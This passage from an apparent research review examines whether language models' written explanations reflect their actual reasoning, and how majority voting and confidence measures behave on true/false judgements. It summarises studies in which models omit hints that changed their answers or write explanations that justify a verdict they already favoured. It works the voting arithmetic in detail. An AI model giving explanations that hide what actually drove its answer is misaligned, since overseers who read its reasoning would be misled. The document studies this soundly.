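Cox and colleagues recorded the numbers inside the network (its activations) at the last token before the explanation. On 500 training questions, they subtracted the average activations before a "no" verdict from the average before a "yes". They then measured how closely the activations for each of 500 new questions pointed in the direction of this difference. The table shows how well this measure predicted the verdict that the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, gave after explaining, scored by AUROC. The last two columns cover 50 questions per task that the model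 had answered correctly, and show how often its verdict changed when they replaced the explanation with three dots or with a misleading version.

| Task | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with explanation | AUROC before explaining | Changed by dots | Changed by misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social rules | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
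| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

Cox and colleagues could predict nearly all of the model's verdicts on anachronisms and social rules before it wrote anything, and explaining first barely improved its accuracy on these tasks. Their predictions were least reliable on logic, where explaining helped most. The justification view therefore fits the first two tasks well, while the computation view fits logic better.

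The sport results show that a predictable verdict can still depend on the explanation. Predictions of one model's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.956, but replacing the explanation with dots changed half of the verdicts. Perhaps the model had the relevant information before explaining but could not turn it into a verdict without writing. The same replacement changed between 10% and 32% of the other four models' sport verdicts.

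The anachronism results count against this view. Gemma could reach the right verdict without its explanation, but it changed that verdict 70% of the time when the explanation contained a misleading edit. A model that favours a verdict in advance can therefore still give the opposite one when the text before its answer supports it.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the model's activations towards the opposite verdict while it wrote. This changed verdicts more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. Asked about a sentence on Lionel Messi, one model wrote that he is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. Another wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they are.

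If the model wrote its explanation to fit a verdict, we would expect invented premises like the one about Messi. But in a sample of 200 explanations that led to changed verdicts, a model acting as judge found only 47 with a false premise that supported the verdict. It found 40 with true premises that did not support the verdict, and 108 with both problems. The size of this last group suggests that the push often damaged the model's reasoning in general. Cox and colleagues also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so the push may have changed some verdicts directly rather than through the explanation.

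The same methods worked less well on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its verdicts were much harder to predict in advance except on anachronisms, and pushing the activations hardly changed them. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of their answers while explaining. Their method of pushing the activations may also be unsuited to such models.

### How a strong preference shapes the text

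Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the probabilities of a model's direct answers to measure how strongly it favoured one option. Their main analysis covers Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice commonsense questions. When Mistral strongly favoured an option, it wrote shorter explanations that focused on that option, gave fewer reasons against the others, and usually supported its original choice.

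They also gave one model an explanation that another model had written in support of a different answer. On the commonsense questions, the models followed the explanation in about half of the cases where they had been confident, and in 78–83% of the cases where they had been unsure. A strong preference therefore affects both what a model writes and how much it relies on the text when answering.

Wan and colleagues also gave three models StrategyQA's yes/no questions with and without the facts needed to answer them, which helps to separate this view from the recall view. If explaining helps mainly by recalling those facts, it should help less when the prompt already contains them.

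| Model | Gain from explaining, without facts | Gain from explaining, with facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +3.5 | +7.4 |
| Llama3-8B | +2.6 | +5.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | +3.5 | +2.6 |

The gain grew for two of the models and shrank slightly for the third, which counts against recall as the main source of the gains in these models. Wan and colleagues argue that models without the facts rely more on their initial preference, so an explanation changes their answers less. The computation view gives a simpler account, in which combining facts takes computation that only helps if the facts are available and correct.

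### Incomplete explanations that still matter

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short explanation cannot list everything that affected a large network's answer, so it may leave out the hint and still contain reasoning that the model used.

They first reproduced the usual result on StrategyQA and two multiple-choice sets, where at least 80% of the explanations from three small models failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced these explanations with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In those cases, the explanation had affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

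To measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the explanation, they combined prompts and explanations that do not normally occur together. Let p(prompt, explanation) be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(hint, original explanation) − p(no hint, original explanation)

indirect effect = p(no hint, explanation written with the hint) − p(no hint, original explanation)

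Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.20 with neither the hint nor the new explanation, 0.45 with only the hint, and 0.50 with only the new explanation. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.30. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a statistically significant indirect effect for every small model on every task. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect. They also found a significant indirect effect for the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA.

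These results show that explanations can influence answers, but not that the models reasoned impartially. A hint may make the model favour an answer, and the model may then write an explanation that both justifies that answer and makes it more likely. Turpin and colleagues' finding that explaining can make models more susceptible to hints is consistent with this.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that explanations often omit a hint simply because they are short. When they sampled 16 explanations per question from Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 16 samples would give about the same figure if each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor. More samples made little difference for the small models when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

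Another weakness is that the model they used to detect mentions of a hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. But their findings did not change when they repeated the replacement test on explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

### Whether voting makes explanations more faithful

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on 100 school arithmetic problems with numerical answers, using 1, 5 or 20 explanations per problem. Mehta counted an explanation as faithful if its answer differed from the model's direct answer, because the explanation then appeared to have changed the result.

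| Model | Faithful, 1 sample | Faithful, 5 samples | Faithful, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 51.0% | 49.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.0% | 89.1% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 44.0% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.0% | 21.2% | 21.7% |

Mehta concludes that the effect of voting on faithfulness depends on the model. But voting cannot raise the faithfulness score, because Mehta scored each explanation separately and the vote only counts the answers. The expected score is therefore the same for 1, 5 and 20 samples, and Claude's jump from 27.0% to 89.1% is probably an error in the experiment. Claude's reported accuracy for five samples, 74.3%, is also impossible with 100 problems, which suggests that some results are missing.

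The score also depends heavily on how often direct answers are wrong. DeepSeek was right on 98% of the problems after one explanation, so the direct answer was wrong in nearly all of the 44% of cases where the two answers differed. A model that could solve every problem directly would score close to zero, however carefully it worked through them in writing.

The measure would be even less informative for truth judgements. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time whether it answers directly or explains first, and the two verdicts are independent. They would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of claims, because there are only two possible verdicts. Agreement between a direct verdict and an explained one is therefore weak evidence that the explanation only justified a verdict the model already favoured. If a model does favour a wrong verdict from the start, many of its explanations may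 support that verdict, and the majority verdict will be wrong too.

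## When a majority vote over two answers helps or harms

A larger vote is more likely to be right than a smaller one on questions where the model's explanations lead to the right verdict more than half the time, and less likely to be right where they do so less than half the time. Voting can therefore raise average accuracy even though it makes a wrong answer more likely on many questions.

### The arithmetic of a vote

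Let q be the success rate on a question, and suppose a program samples n explanations, with n odd so that the vote cannot tie. The samples are independent, so the probability that a particular group of k samples is right and the rest are wrong is q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k). There are C(n, k) such groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The majority is right when k is more than half of n:

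P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), summed over all k greater than n/2

Take five votes on a question with a success rate of 0.6:

| Right votes | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² | 0.346 |
| 4 | 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 0.6⁵ | 0.078 |
| Total | | 0.683 |

For the second question, with a success rate of 0.4, the total is 0.317. This and the first question's total of 0.683, at a success rate of 0.6, add up to 1 because the second question is the first with right and wrong swapped.

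Adding votes improves accuracy slowly when the success rate of a single answer is only slightly above one half. At a success rate of 0.6, a majority vote over 25 answers is correct 84.6% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 votes. At 0.55, reaching 95% takes about 270.

Adding two votes to an odd number n can change the result only if the first n votes were split by a single vote and both new votes go to the losing side. Let m = (n + 1)/2, the smallest possible majority. The probability that the two votes turn a wrong majority into a right one, minus the probability that they do the opposite, is

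C(n, m) × [q(1 − q)]^m × (2q − 1)

The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below, so each further pair of votes on a given question has an effect in the same direction. The middle factor shrinks as m grows, and it shrinks faster the further q is from one half.

Liu (2026) proves in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that an even number of votes is no better than the odd number just below it if ties are broken at random. On a two-answer question, a vote over 40 explanations is therefore just as accurate as a vote over 39.

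### One wrong answer or many

Voting can pick the right answer even when a model is usually wrong, if the question has more than two possible answers. Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem correctly 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer is three times as common as any other, so it wins the vote if the model is sampled enough times.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a bound for such cases. If there are M possible answers and the right one is more probable than each rival by at least θ, it wins a vote of n samples with probability at least

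1 − (M − 1) × e^(−nθ²/2)

If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, there are eight possible answers (M = 8), and the right one leads each wrong one by at least 20 percentage points (θ = 0.2), then the right answer wins a vote of 200 samples with probability at least 87%. On a true/false claim with the same success rate, the other 70% all goes to the one wrong verdict. The right verdict then wins with probability at most e^(−2n(½ − q)²), where n is the number of samples and q is the success rate. For n = 200 and q = 0.3, that is less than one in a million.

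The right answer to an open question thus only has to be more common than any single wrong answer, but on a two-answer question it needs more than half of the samples. Four-option questions lie in between. The right option can win with 35% of the samples if no wrong option has more than 34%.

### Voting over direct answers

A majority vote over many one-word answers to a fixed prompt returns the verdict the model already favours. Changing the temperature does not alter this, because the favoured verdict's probability stays above one half at any temperature above 0. Software applies a temperature T by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the favoured verdict has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, it has a probability of 0.67 at temperature 2 and 0.999 at temperature 0.2.

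A majority vote over five samples at temperature 2 returns the favoured verdict 79% of the time, slightly less often than a single sample at temperature 1. A vote can therefore look useful when it is only removing noise that the higher temperature added.

Liu's experiments with direct yes/no answers fit this account. When Llama 3.1-8B judged whether two questions were duplicates, a majority vote over five answers raised its accuracy by 2.57 percentage points at temperature 2 but lowered it by 0.06 at temperature 0.2. The higher temperature also lowered the accuracy of a single answer. Qwen2.5-7B's answers hardly varied, and five votes raised its accuracy by at most 0.17 points on either of Liu's two tasks at any of three temperatures.

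Changing the prompt between samples can help more. In one test, Liu reworded the question for each sample and found that three votes raised the accuracy of a small model, Phi-4-mini, by 4.65 points. Because the temperature was again 2, those votes averaged over sampling noise as well as wordings, and the test does not separate the two effects.

A vote over explanations is not tied to the direct answer in this way, because explaining first can shift the model's overall preference.

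### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Real test sets mix questions with different success rates. Suppose that 60% of the questions on a test have a success rate of 0.8 and the other 40% have a success rate of 0.3. The formula gives these accuracies:

| Votes | Easier questions (60%) | Harder questions (40%) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.624 |
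| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.126 | 0.630 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.078 | 0.624 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.610 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.601 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 |

Overall accuracy rises by three points and then falls back to where it started. Accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly because 0.8 is far from one half, and by 11 votes it has almost no room left to improve. Accuracy on the harder questions changes more slowly because 0.3 is closer to one half, so it keeps falling after accuracy on the easier questions has levelled off.

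Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, analysed tests of this kind. If a share a of the questions has success rate p, above one half, and the rest have success rate r, below one half, the best number of votes is roughly

2 × log[ a(2p − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2r)) ] / log[ r(1 − r) / (p(1 − p)) ]

For the test above, this is 5.96. In the exact calculation, five votes do better than seven by less than 0.01 percentage points.

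The opposite shape is possible too. If the success rates are 0.65 and 0.1, the harder questions settle first, and accuracy can fall before it rises. (The theorem in the paper states the conditions for these shapes incorrectly, but the formula for each extra pair of votes in its proof gives the right ones.)

Accuracy with one vote equals the average success rate across questions. With unlimited votes, it equals the share of questions whose success rate is above one half. Unlimited voting therefore helps only if that share is larger than the average success rate. In the example both are 0.600, so unlimited voting doesn't change accuracy.

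Chen and colleagues also tested voting in practice by having GPT-3.5 check 500 claims from AVERITEC, a fact-checking test with four possible verdicts (supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence). Accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so voting made it more reliable. On another, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over many samples was almost always wrong.

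### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet studied majority decisions in 1785. The simplest form of his jury theorem assumes that jurors vote independently and are each right with the same probability. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if that probability is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below one half.

The theorem applies to each question separately, using the model's success rate on that question, so it can't be applied to average accuracy over different questions. If a model had a 60% chance of being right on every question, majority voting would raise its accuracy to 68.3% with five votes and close to 100% with many. Accuracy on the mixed test also starts at 60%, but it never rises above 63.0%.

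The samples for a given question are independent, because the program draws each explanation without reference to the others. Across the whole test, however, samples for the same question are correlated, because they share that question's difficulty. When the program draws two samples for a random question from the mixed test, the second is right 70% of the time if the first is right, but only 45% of the time if the first is wrong. This is because a question whose first sample is right is probably one of the easier ones.

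Liu measures this with the correlation between two samples on the same question. Let μ be the average success rate and ν the probability that both samples are right:

ρ = (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ))

In the mixed test, ν = 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.42, so ρ = (0.42 − 0.36) / 0.24 = 0.25.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective committee size, the number of fully independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of n correlated ones:

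effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the mixed test, five votes have an effective size of 2.5 independent votes, and 40 have an effective size of 3.7. The effective size never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 4 here, however many samples the program draws.

Even this small effective size overstates how much voting helps. Four independent voters who were each right 60% of the time would score 64.8%, more than the mixed test reaches with any number of votes. The overstatement arises because effective size measures how much the share of right votes varies from question to question, while the vote's accuracy depends on whether that share is above or below one half on each question.

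Liu shows that the correlation alone reveals little about larger votes. Suppose someone draws two samples per question on a test with known answers and finds that both are right on 42% of questions, only one is right on 36%, and neither is right on 22%. These figures match the mixed test, but they also match many other combinations of success rates. Depending on the combination, accuracy could be anywhere from 58.2% to 67.2% with three votes, and from about 24% to 96% with unlimited votes. Small gains from a few votes therefore don't reliably predict how accurate 40 votes would be.

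Samples can share a bias as well as a level of difficulty. Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, found that voting lowered accuracy on tasks with long texts. Models rely too heavily on certain parts of a long text, and because all the samples have this bias, voting amplifies the resulting errors.

### Harm on most questions, gains on average

Bahuguna's experiment in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, where voting lowered the chance of success on most questions, used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Average accuracy moved the other way:

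| Model | Questions harmed by voting | One sample | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

The average rose because a few large gains outweighed many losses. The largest gains on a single question were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. Voting can lower accuracy by at most five points on a question that a model answers correctly 5% of the time, but it can raise accuracy from 35% to nearly 100% when the model's errors are spread over three other options.

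However, Qwen's average gain is not robust. Voting left Qwen's accuracy unchanged at 31.8% on the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside to test predictions made in advance. Llama is also a weak example, because guessing would score 25%.

The percentages do not carry over to true/false judgements. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, and with four options the correct answer can win the vote even when the success rate is below 50%. With two answers, voting helps only when the success rate is already above 50%. That leaves less than 50 points to gain, so gains of 66 or 70 points are impossible.

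With two possible answers, voting can still raise average accuracy while harming many questions. In the mixed test, taking a majority of five votes raises accuracy by three points but lowers the chance of a correct answer on 40% of the questions. Voting harms only questions that the model gets wrong more than half the time, so the share of harmed questions must be less than twice the average error rate. That share is therefore below 20% for a model that is right 90% of the time and below 80% for one that is right 60% of the time.

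Knowing in advance which questions to put to a vote would help. Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight samples, stops if at least three quarters agree, and otherwise votes over 64. It used about a third fewer samples than always voting over 64, but accuracy was no higher for either model.

On a two-answer question, the votes split 70–30 whether the success rate is 0.3 or 0.7, so the split doesn't show whether the majority is right. Anyone who knew that the success rate was below one half could get the right answer by reversing the majority verdict. Deciding when to distrust a vote on a true/false claim is therefore as hard as judging the claim.

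### Switching reasoning on and off

Majority voting may work differently for reasoning models than for models that answer more directly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the two by running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and off. The models answered each question eight times, across three test sets of open mathematics problems and two of multiple-choice questions.

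The first measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. Thinking raised it in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, for example, it rose from 65.0% to 77.1%. This makes voting less effective, because wrong answers that agree are harder to outvote.

That result cannot carry over to true/false judgements, where the probability is 100% whether the model thinks or not.

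The second measure was the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right. Thinking lowered this share in all ten comparisons, from an average of 0.369 to 0.136. This finding matters more here because a majority vote between two options picks the wrong answer on those questions. If a true/false test had the same shares, a majority vote over unlimited answers would score roughly 63% without thinking and 86% with it.

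The shares would probably differ on true/false questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time and lands in the mostly wrong group, while a model that guesses between two verdicts is right about half the time. The reduction varied widely between test sets. It was smallest for Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond, where the share fell from 47.0% to 33.9%, and largest for Qwen3-32B on a set of competition problems, where it fell by a factor of 6.5.

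Althoubi's results also suggest that voting adds so little to accurate models because they have less room to improve. On one set of mathematics problems, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by about 1.1 points for reasoning models, which started out more accurate, and 3.5 points for the others. Both groups' error rates fell by about a quarter.

On questions that a model mostly got wrong, the most common answer was still right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for other models. This can't happen in a true/false vote, because a verdict with fewer than half of the votes loses.

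### Weighting the votes

A vote could weight each sample by its confidence. Suppose three samples answer "true" with 60% confidence each and two answer "false" with 95%. The weighted totals are 1.80 and 1.90, so "false" wins although it has fewer votes. This helps if correct samples tend to have higher confidence than incorrect ones on the same question.

Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five test sets, for a total of 280 combinations. The weights came from measures such as token probabilities, the length of the explanation and the model's own check of its answer. None significantly improved on plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, 5 of the 280 looked significant, fewer than the 14 expected by chance alone.

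Weighting the votes did not noticeably change accuracy, mainly because weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote did better in 56.3% of those cases. The study used only eight samples per question, so it may have missed benefits that appear in larger votes.

Bahuguna found a likely cause by measuring the odds Qwen2.5-7B assigned to its chosen option as it wrote the answer. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, these odds were typically hundreds of millions to one, so the explanation had evidently already determined the answer. Across questions, the odds were somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but among samples of the same question there was no detectable difference. A measure can therefore help identify which questions are hard for a model even if it doesn't help identify which samples to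 trust.

A measure's relationship to correctness can even reverse within the same model. In Althoubi's study, a higher probability for the answer token was associated with right answers when Qwen3-8B's thinking mode was off, and with wrong answers when it was on. Someone who set the vote weights using one mode would favour the wrong samples in the other.

These experiments used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but weighting is no easier on two-answer questions. The weights still have to separate right samples from wrong ones on the same question, and when the majority is wrong, the right samples need more total weight than the wrong ones.

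### Overriding the majority

Another approach is to replace the majority verdict when further evidence contradicts it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call a replacement a rescue if it corrects a wrong answer and a regression if it makes a right answer wrong. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of questions.

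One study tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions, starting from a vote over 16 samples. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples only 43% of the time, so choosing among those samples could not have fixed most of the errors.

True/false judgements lack this difficulty, because whenever the majority verdict is wrong, the other verdict is right. Every override is then either a rescue or a regression. If a share s of overrides are rescues, the change in accuracy is

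(share of verdicts overridden) × (2s − 1)

A method that overrides a majority vote improves accuracy only if it is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. Being right more than half the time overall is not enough. Suppose a vote is right on 80 of 100 claims, and a second method disagrees with it on 20 of them. If the second method is right on 8 of those 20, overriding the vote lowers accuracy from 80% to 76%, even though the second method on its own is right on 76 of the 100 claims.

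Ma and Zhang collected eight further responses and overrode the vote when enough of them agreed on a different answer, with the threshold set between five and eight. More reasoning from the same model almost never led to an override. Running programs written by the model worked better. When six of the eight had to agree, the programs corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. A program's output is partly independent of the model's written reasoning, although the model can make the same mistake in both. Running a program cannot settle most factual claims, so looking up a source would be the closer equivalent for them.

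A second model helped when it was more accurate than the first. But combining the two did not clearly beat using the better model alone, and the weaker model's 16 samples often made the result worse.

### Consensus as a check of truth

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting directly on two-answer questions. They drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models and compared five ways of combining them. These are their results at temperature 1 on 100 BoolQ questions:

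| Model | Average single sample | Majority vote | Weighted by stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 71.2% |

Voting helped two models and made no difference to the other three. Weighting by confidence helped some models and hurt others, by at most about four questions. With 100 questions, such changes could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that neither method helps reliably, but they don't rule out a gain of several points.

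They are also a weak test of self-consistency, because the prompts asked only for the verdict. The GPT-OSS models are partial exceptions because, as reasoning models, they may write an explanation before even a one-word reply.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried a rule called "surprisingly popular", which can overturn a wrong majority. Each voter gives a verdict and predicts how others will vote, and the rule picks the verdict that gets more votes than predicted. Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% to agree, while 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for no. Since 20% say no, the rule picks "no", the correct answer.

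The rule needs a minority that knows the answer and expects the majority to get it wrong. Samples from a single model draw on the same stored knowledge, so they rarely contain such a minority. On BoolQ, the rule's accuracy was within about two points of the majority vote's for every model.

On 35 yes/no questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, every model did far worse than guessing. GPT-OSS-120B scored 11.7% with one sample and 8.7% with a vote. The exam was built from questions that leading models had answered wrongly, which selects for confident errors when the questions are yes/no. The scores show how voting performs when success rates are low, but they are little evidence of how often success rates are this low on ordinary claims.

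The study's results on Com2Sense are hard to accept. It lists GPT-OSS-120B at 65.0% for single samples and 41.2% for the majority vote. If both figures are right, single samples must have been correct at least 40% of the time, on average, on the questions that the vote got wrong. Votes that close should often change from one set of samples to another, yet the majority verdict differed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. A scoring error seems more likely.

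Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on school arithmetic by more than ten points with a plain majority vote, without checking the answers. The vote worked because wrong answers to such problems differ from one another. Two-answer questions are the least favourable setting for voting because all the wrong answers to a question are the same. This evidence does not fit the claims of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who argue that voting works in mathematics because a program can check the answers, and that two-answer questions are the most favourable setting.

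Their central point holds despite these objections. Agreement shows that a model gives the same verdict consistently, but that verdict can still be wrong. Taking more samples from the same model shows more clearly which verdict it prefers, but adds no evidence about the claim.

Different models could in principle give more independent votes, but their errors overlap too. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) found a larger gap on 128 BoolQ questions, where the majority of 13 systems scored 68.2% and the best system scored 82.6%. Only two of those systems had the passage containing the answer,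 and the other eleven could outvote them.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement with other models to choose among 12 candidate solutions from Qwen3-235B. This worked better than Qwen's own majority vote on every test that still left room for improvement, and the paper attributes the gain to errors that the models did not share. On a true/false claim, adding other models' votes can correct a wrong majority only if more than half of the combined votes are right.

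## Whether explaining and voting improve confidence

Even when voting doesn't change the verdict, the split of the votes may help a user decide how much to trust it. The probability the model gives to "True" and any confidence percentage it writes can also help. These figures can differ widely for the same claim, and explaining first does not affect them all in the same way.

### Four sources of confidence

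| Source | How to obtain it | Explanations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probability | Compare "True" and "False" straight after the claim | None |
| Probability after explaining | Compare them once the model has written an explanation | One |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain" | None or one |
| Vote share | Sample many explanations and count the verdicts | Many |

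*Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that sampling one verdict instead of reading its probability discards most of the information, because a "yes" with a probability of 51% looks the same as one with a probability of 99%.

Suppose a model writes five explanations of a claim, and the probability of "True" after each is 0.99, 0.98, 0.02, 0.99 and 0.97. Someone who saw only the third explanation would think the model nearly certain that the claim is false, while someone who saw any one of the others would think it nearly certain that the claim is true. The mean probability is 0.79, and four of the five verdicts are "true", so the vote share is 0.8. The mean and the vote share nearly agree because each probability is already close to 0 or 1, so rounding it to a verdict changes little.

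About 89% of the variance in this example's verdict comes from differences between explanations, so it can't be seen from a single explanation. A verdict that is "true" with probability 0.79 has a variance of 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.166. Once the explanation is fixed, the remaining variance averages 0.018, or about 11% of the total.

### Why one explanation leads to an extreme probability

Most explanations state or clearly imply a verdict before the model answers. After "so the two events were a century apart, and the claim is false", the only likely continuation is "False". The probability of that answer measures how well it fits the explanation, which may be wrong. In the formula for explain-then-answer, this probability is P(A | Q, E) for one explanation, whereas its mean over many explanations estimates P(A | Q).

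*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) calls this effect implicit answer conditioning and describes it in models that take both images and text. As the explanation converges on a conclusion, the probability of that conclusion rises before the model writes the answer. Longer explanations were associated with lower confidence, so length does not seem to be the cause. Bahuguna found that Qwen2.5-7B's odds on its chosen option were typically hundreds of millions to one, which fits this account.

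Models can also have low accuracy on two-answer questions when the probabilities of their answers are close to 1. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on 187 yes/no questions about causes and 250 arguments to classify as valid or invalid. The median probability of the verdict was above 0.995 in three of the four combinations of model and task, and 0.93 for GPT-4o on the arguments. Yet the models' direct verdicts were right only 62–70% of the time.

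Telling the model to think again gave a more useful signal. On the questions about causes, GPT-4 Turbo kept about 38% of its direct verdicts, and 89% of those were right. About 58% of the verdicts it changed had also been right, so its accuracy fell from 70% to 60%. A user would have done better to keep the original verdict and treat a change as a sign that it was less reliable.

### What a vote share measures

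A vote share estimates how strongly the model prefers a verdict, and with few votes the estimate is too high. The majority is by definition the larger side of the split, even when it is larger only by luck. Take a model that ends exactly half of its explanations in "true" and half in "false". Five votes can split in three ways:

| Split | Probability | Majority's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2/32 | 100% |
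| 4–1 | 10/32 | 80% |
| 3–2 | 20/32 | 60% |

The average majority is therefore 69%, although the model has no preference at all. For an even number of votes n, the average is

½ + C(n, n/2) / 2^(n + 1)

which gives 59% for 20 votes. The excess over one half is roughly 0.4/√n, so halving it takes four times as many votes. The inflation is much smaller when the model has a clear preference:

| Votes | Average majority, if the model is split 50–50 | 60–40 | 80–20 |
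|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 76% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 70% | 81% |
| 20 | 59% | 62% | 80% |
| 40 | 56% | 61% | 80% |

Majority votes over only a few answers exaggerate a model's confidence most on the claims it is least sure about. With five votes, the average majority is almost the same size whether the model is split 50–50 or 60–40.

More votes remove this inflation, but the vote share still measures only how stable the verdict is. In the invented test, 60% of the questions have a success rate of 0.8 and the other 40% have a success rate of 0.3. With very many votes, the majority verdict is right with an 80% share on the easier questions and wrong with a 70% share on the harder ones. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.40, which is very poor, but the AUROC is 1 because right verdicts always have the higher share.

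If the success rate on the harder questions were 0.1 instead, the wrong verdicts would have a vote share of 90% and the AUROC would be 0. The votes alone don't show whether high agreement on a given test signals a correct verdict or a wrong one.

Turning a vote share into a probability that the majority is right requires checking votes against known answers. Suppose that 144 claims with known answers had vote shares near 90%, and that the majority was right on 108 of them. A new verdict with a 90% share would then have about a 75% chance of being right, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. This estimate holds only if the new claims resemble the checked ones and the model and prompt stay the same.

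Vote shares can also understate how likely the majority is to be right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) studies many separate voters whose votes are independent given the right answer. If such voters are right 80% of the time on every claim, the majority's share of the vote approaches 80% as their number grows, while the majority becomes almost certain to be right. Singer and colleagues prove that, as the number of voters grows, the share becomes calibrated only if their average accuracy approaches 100%. Samples from one model do not meet the theorem's conditions, because the model's success rate varies from claim to claim.

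They also tested votes on 800 two-answer questions from RTE. The vote share had an expected calibration error of 16.9% with ten human judgements per question, but only 1.5% with different language models as voters. The 1.5% error fits poorly with the paper's general statement that majority votes are underconfident for both people and models. Perhaps the models made the same mistakes often enough to bring the majority's accuracy down to the vote share.

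Across 39 sets of human votes, correcting the vote shares afterwards with a one-parameter adjustment fitted to known answers reduced the average calibration error only from 12.0% to 10.6%. The error fell to 8.5% when the adjustment was applied to an average of the vote share and the output of other methods of combining votes.

### Confidence before and after an explanation

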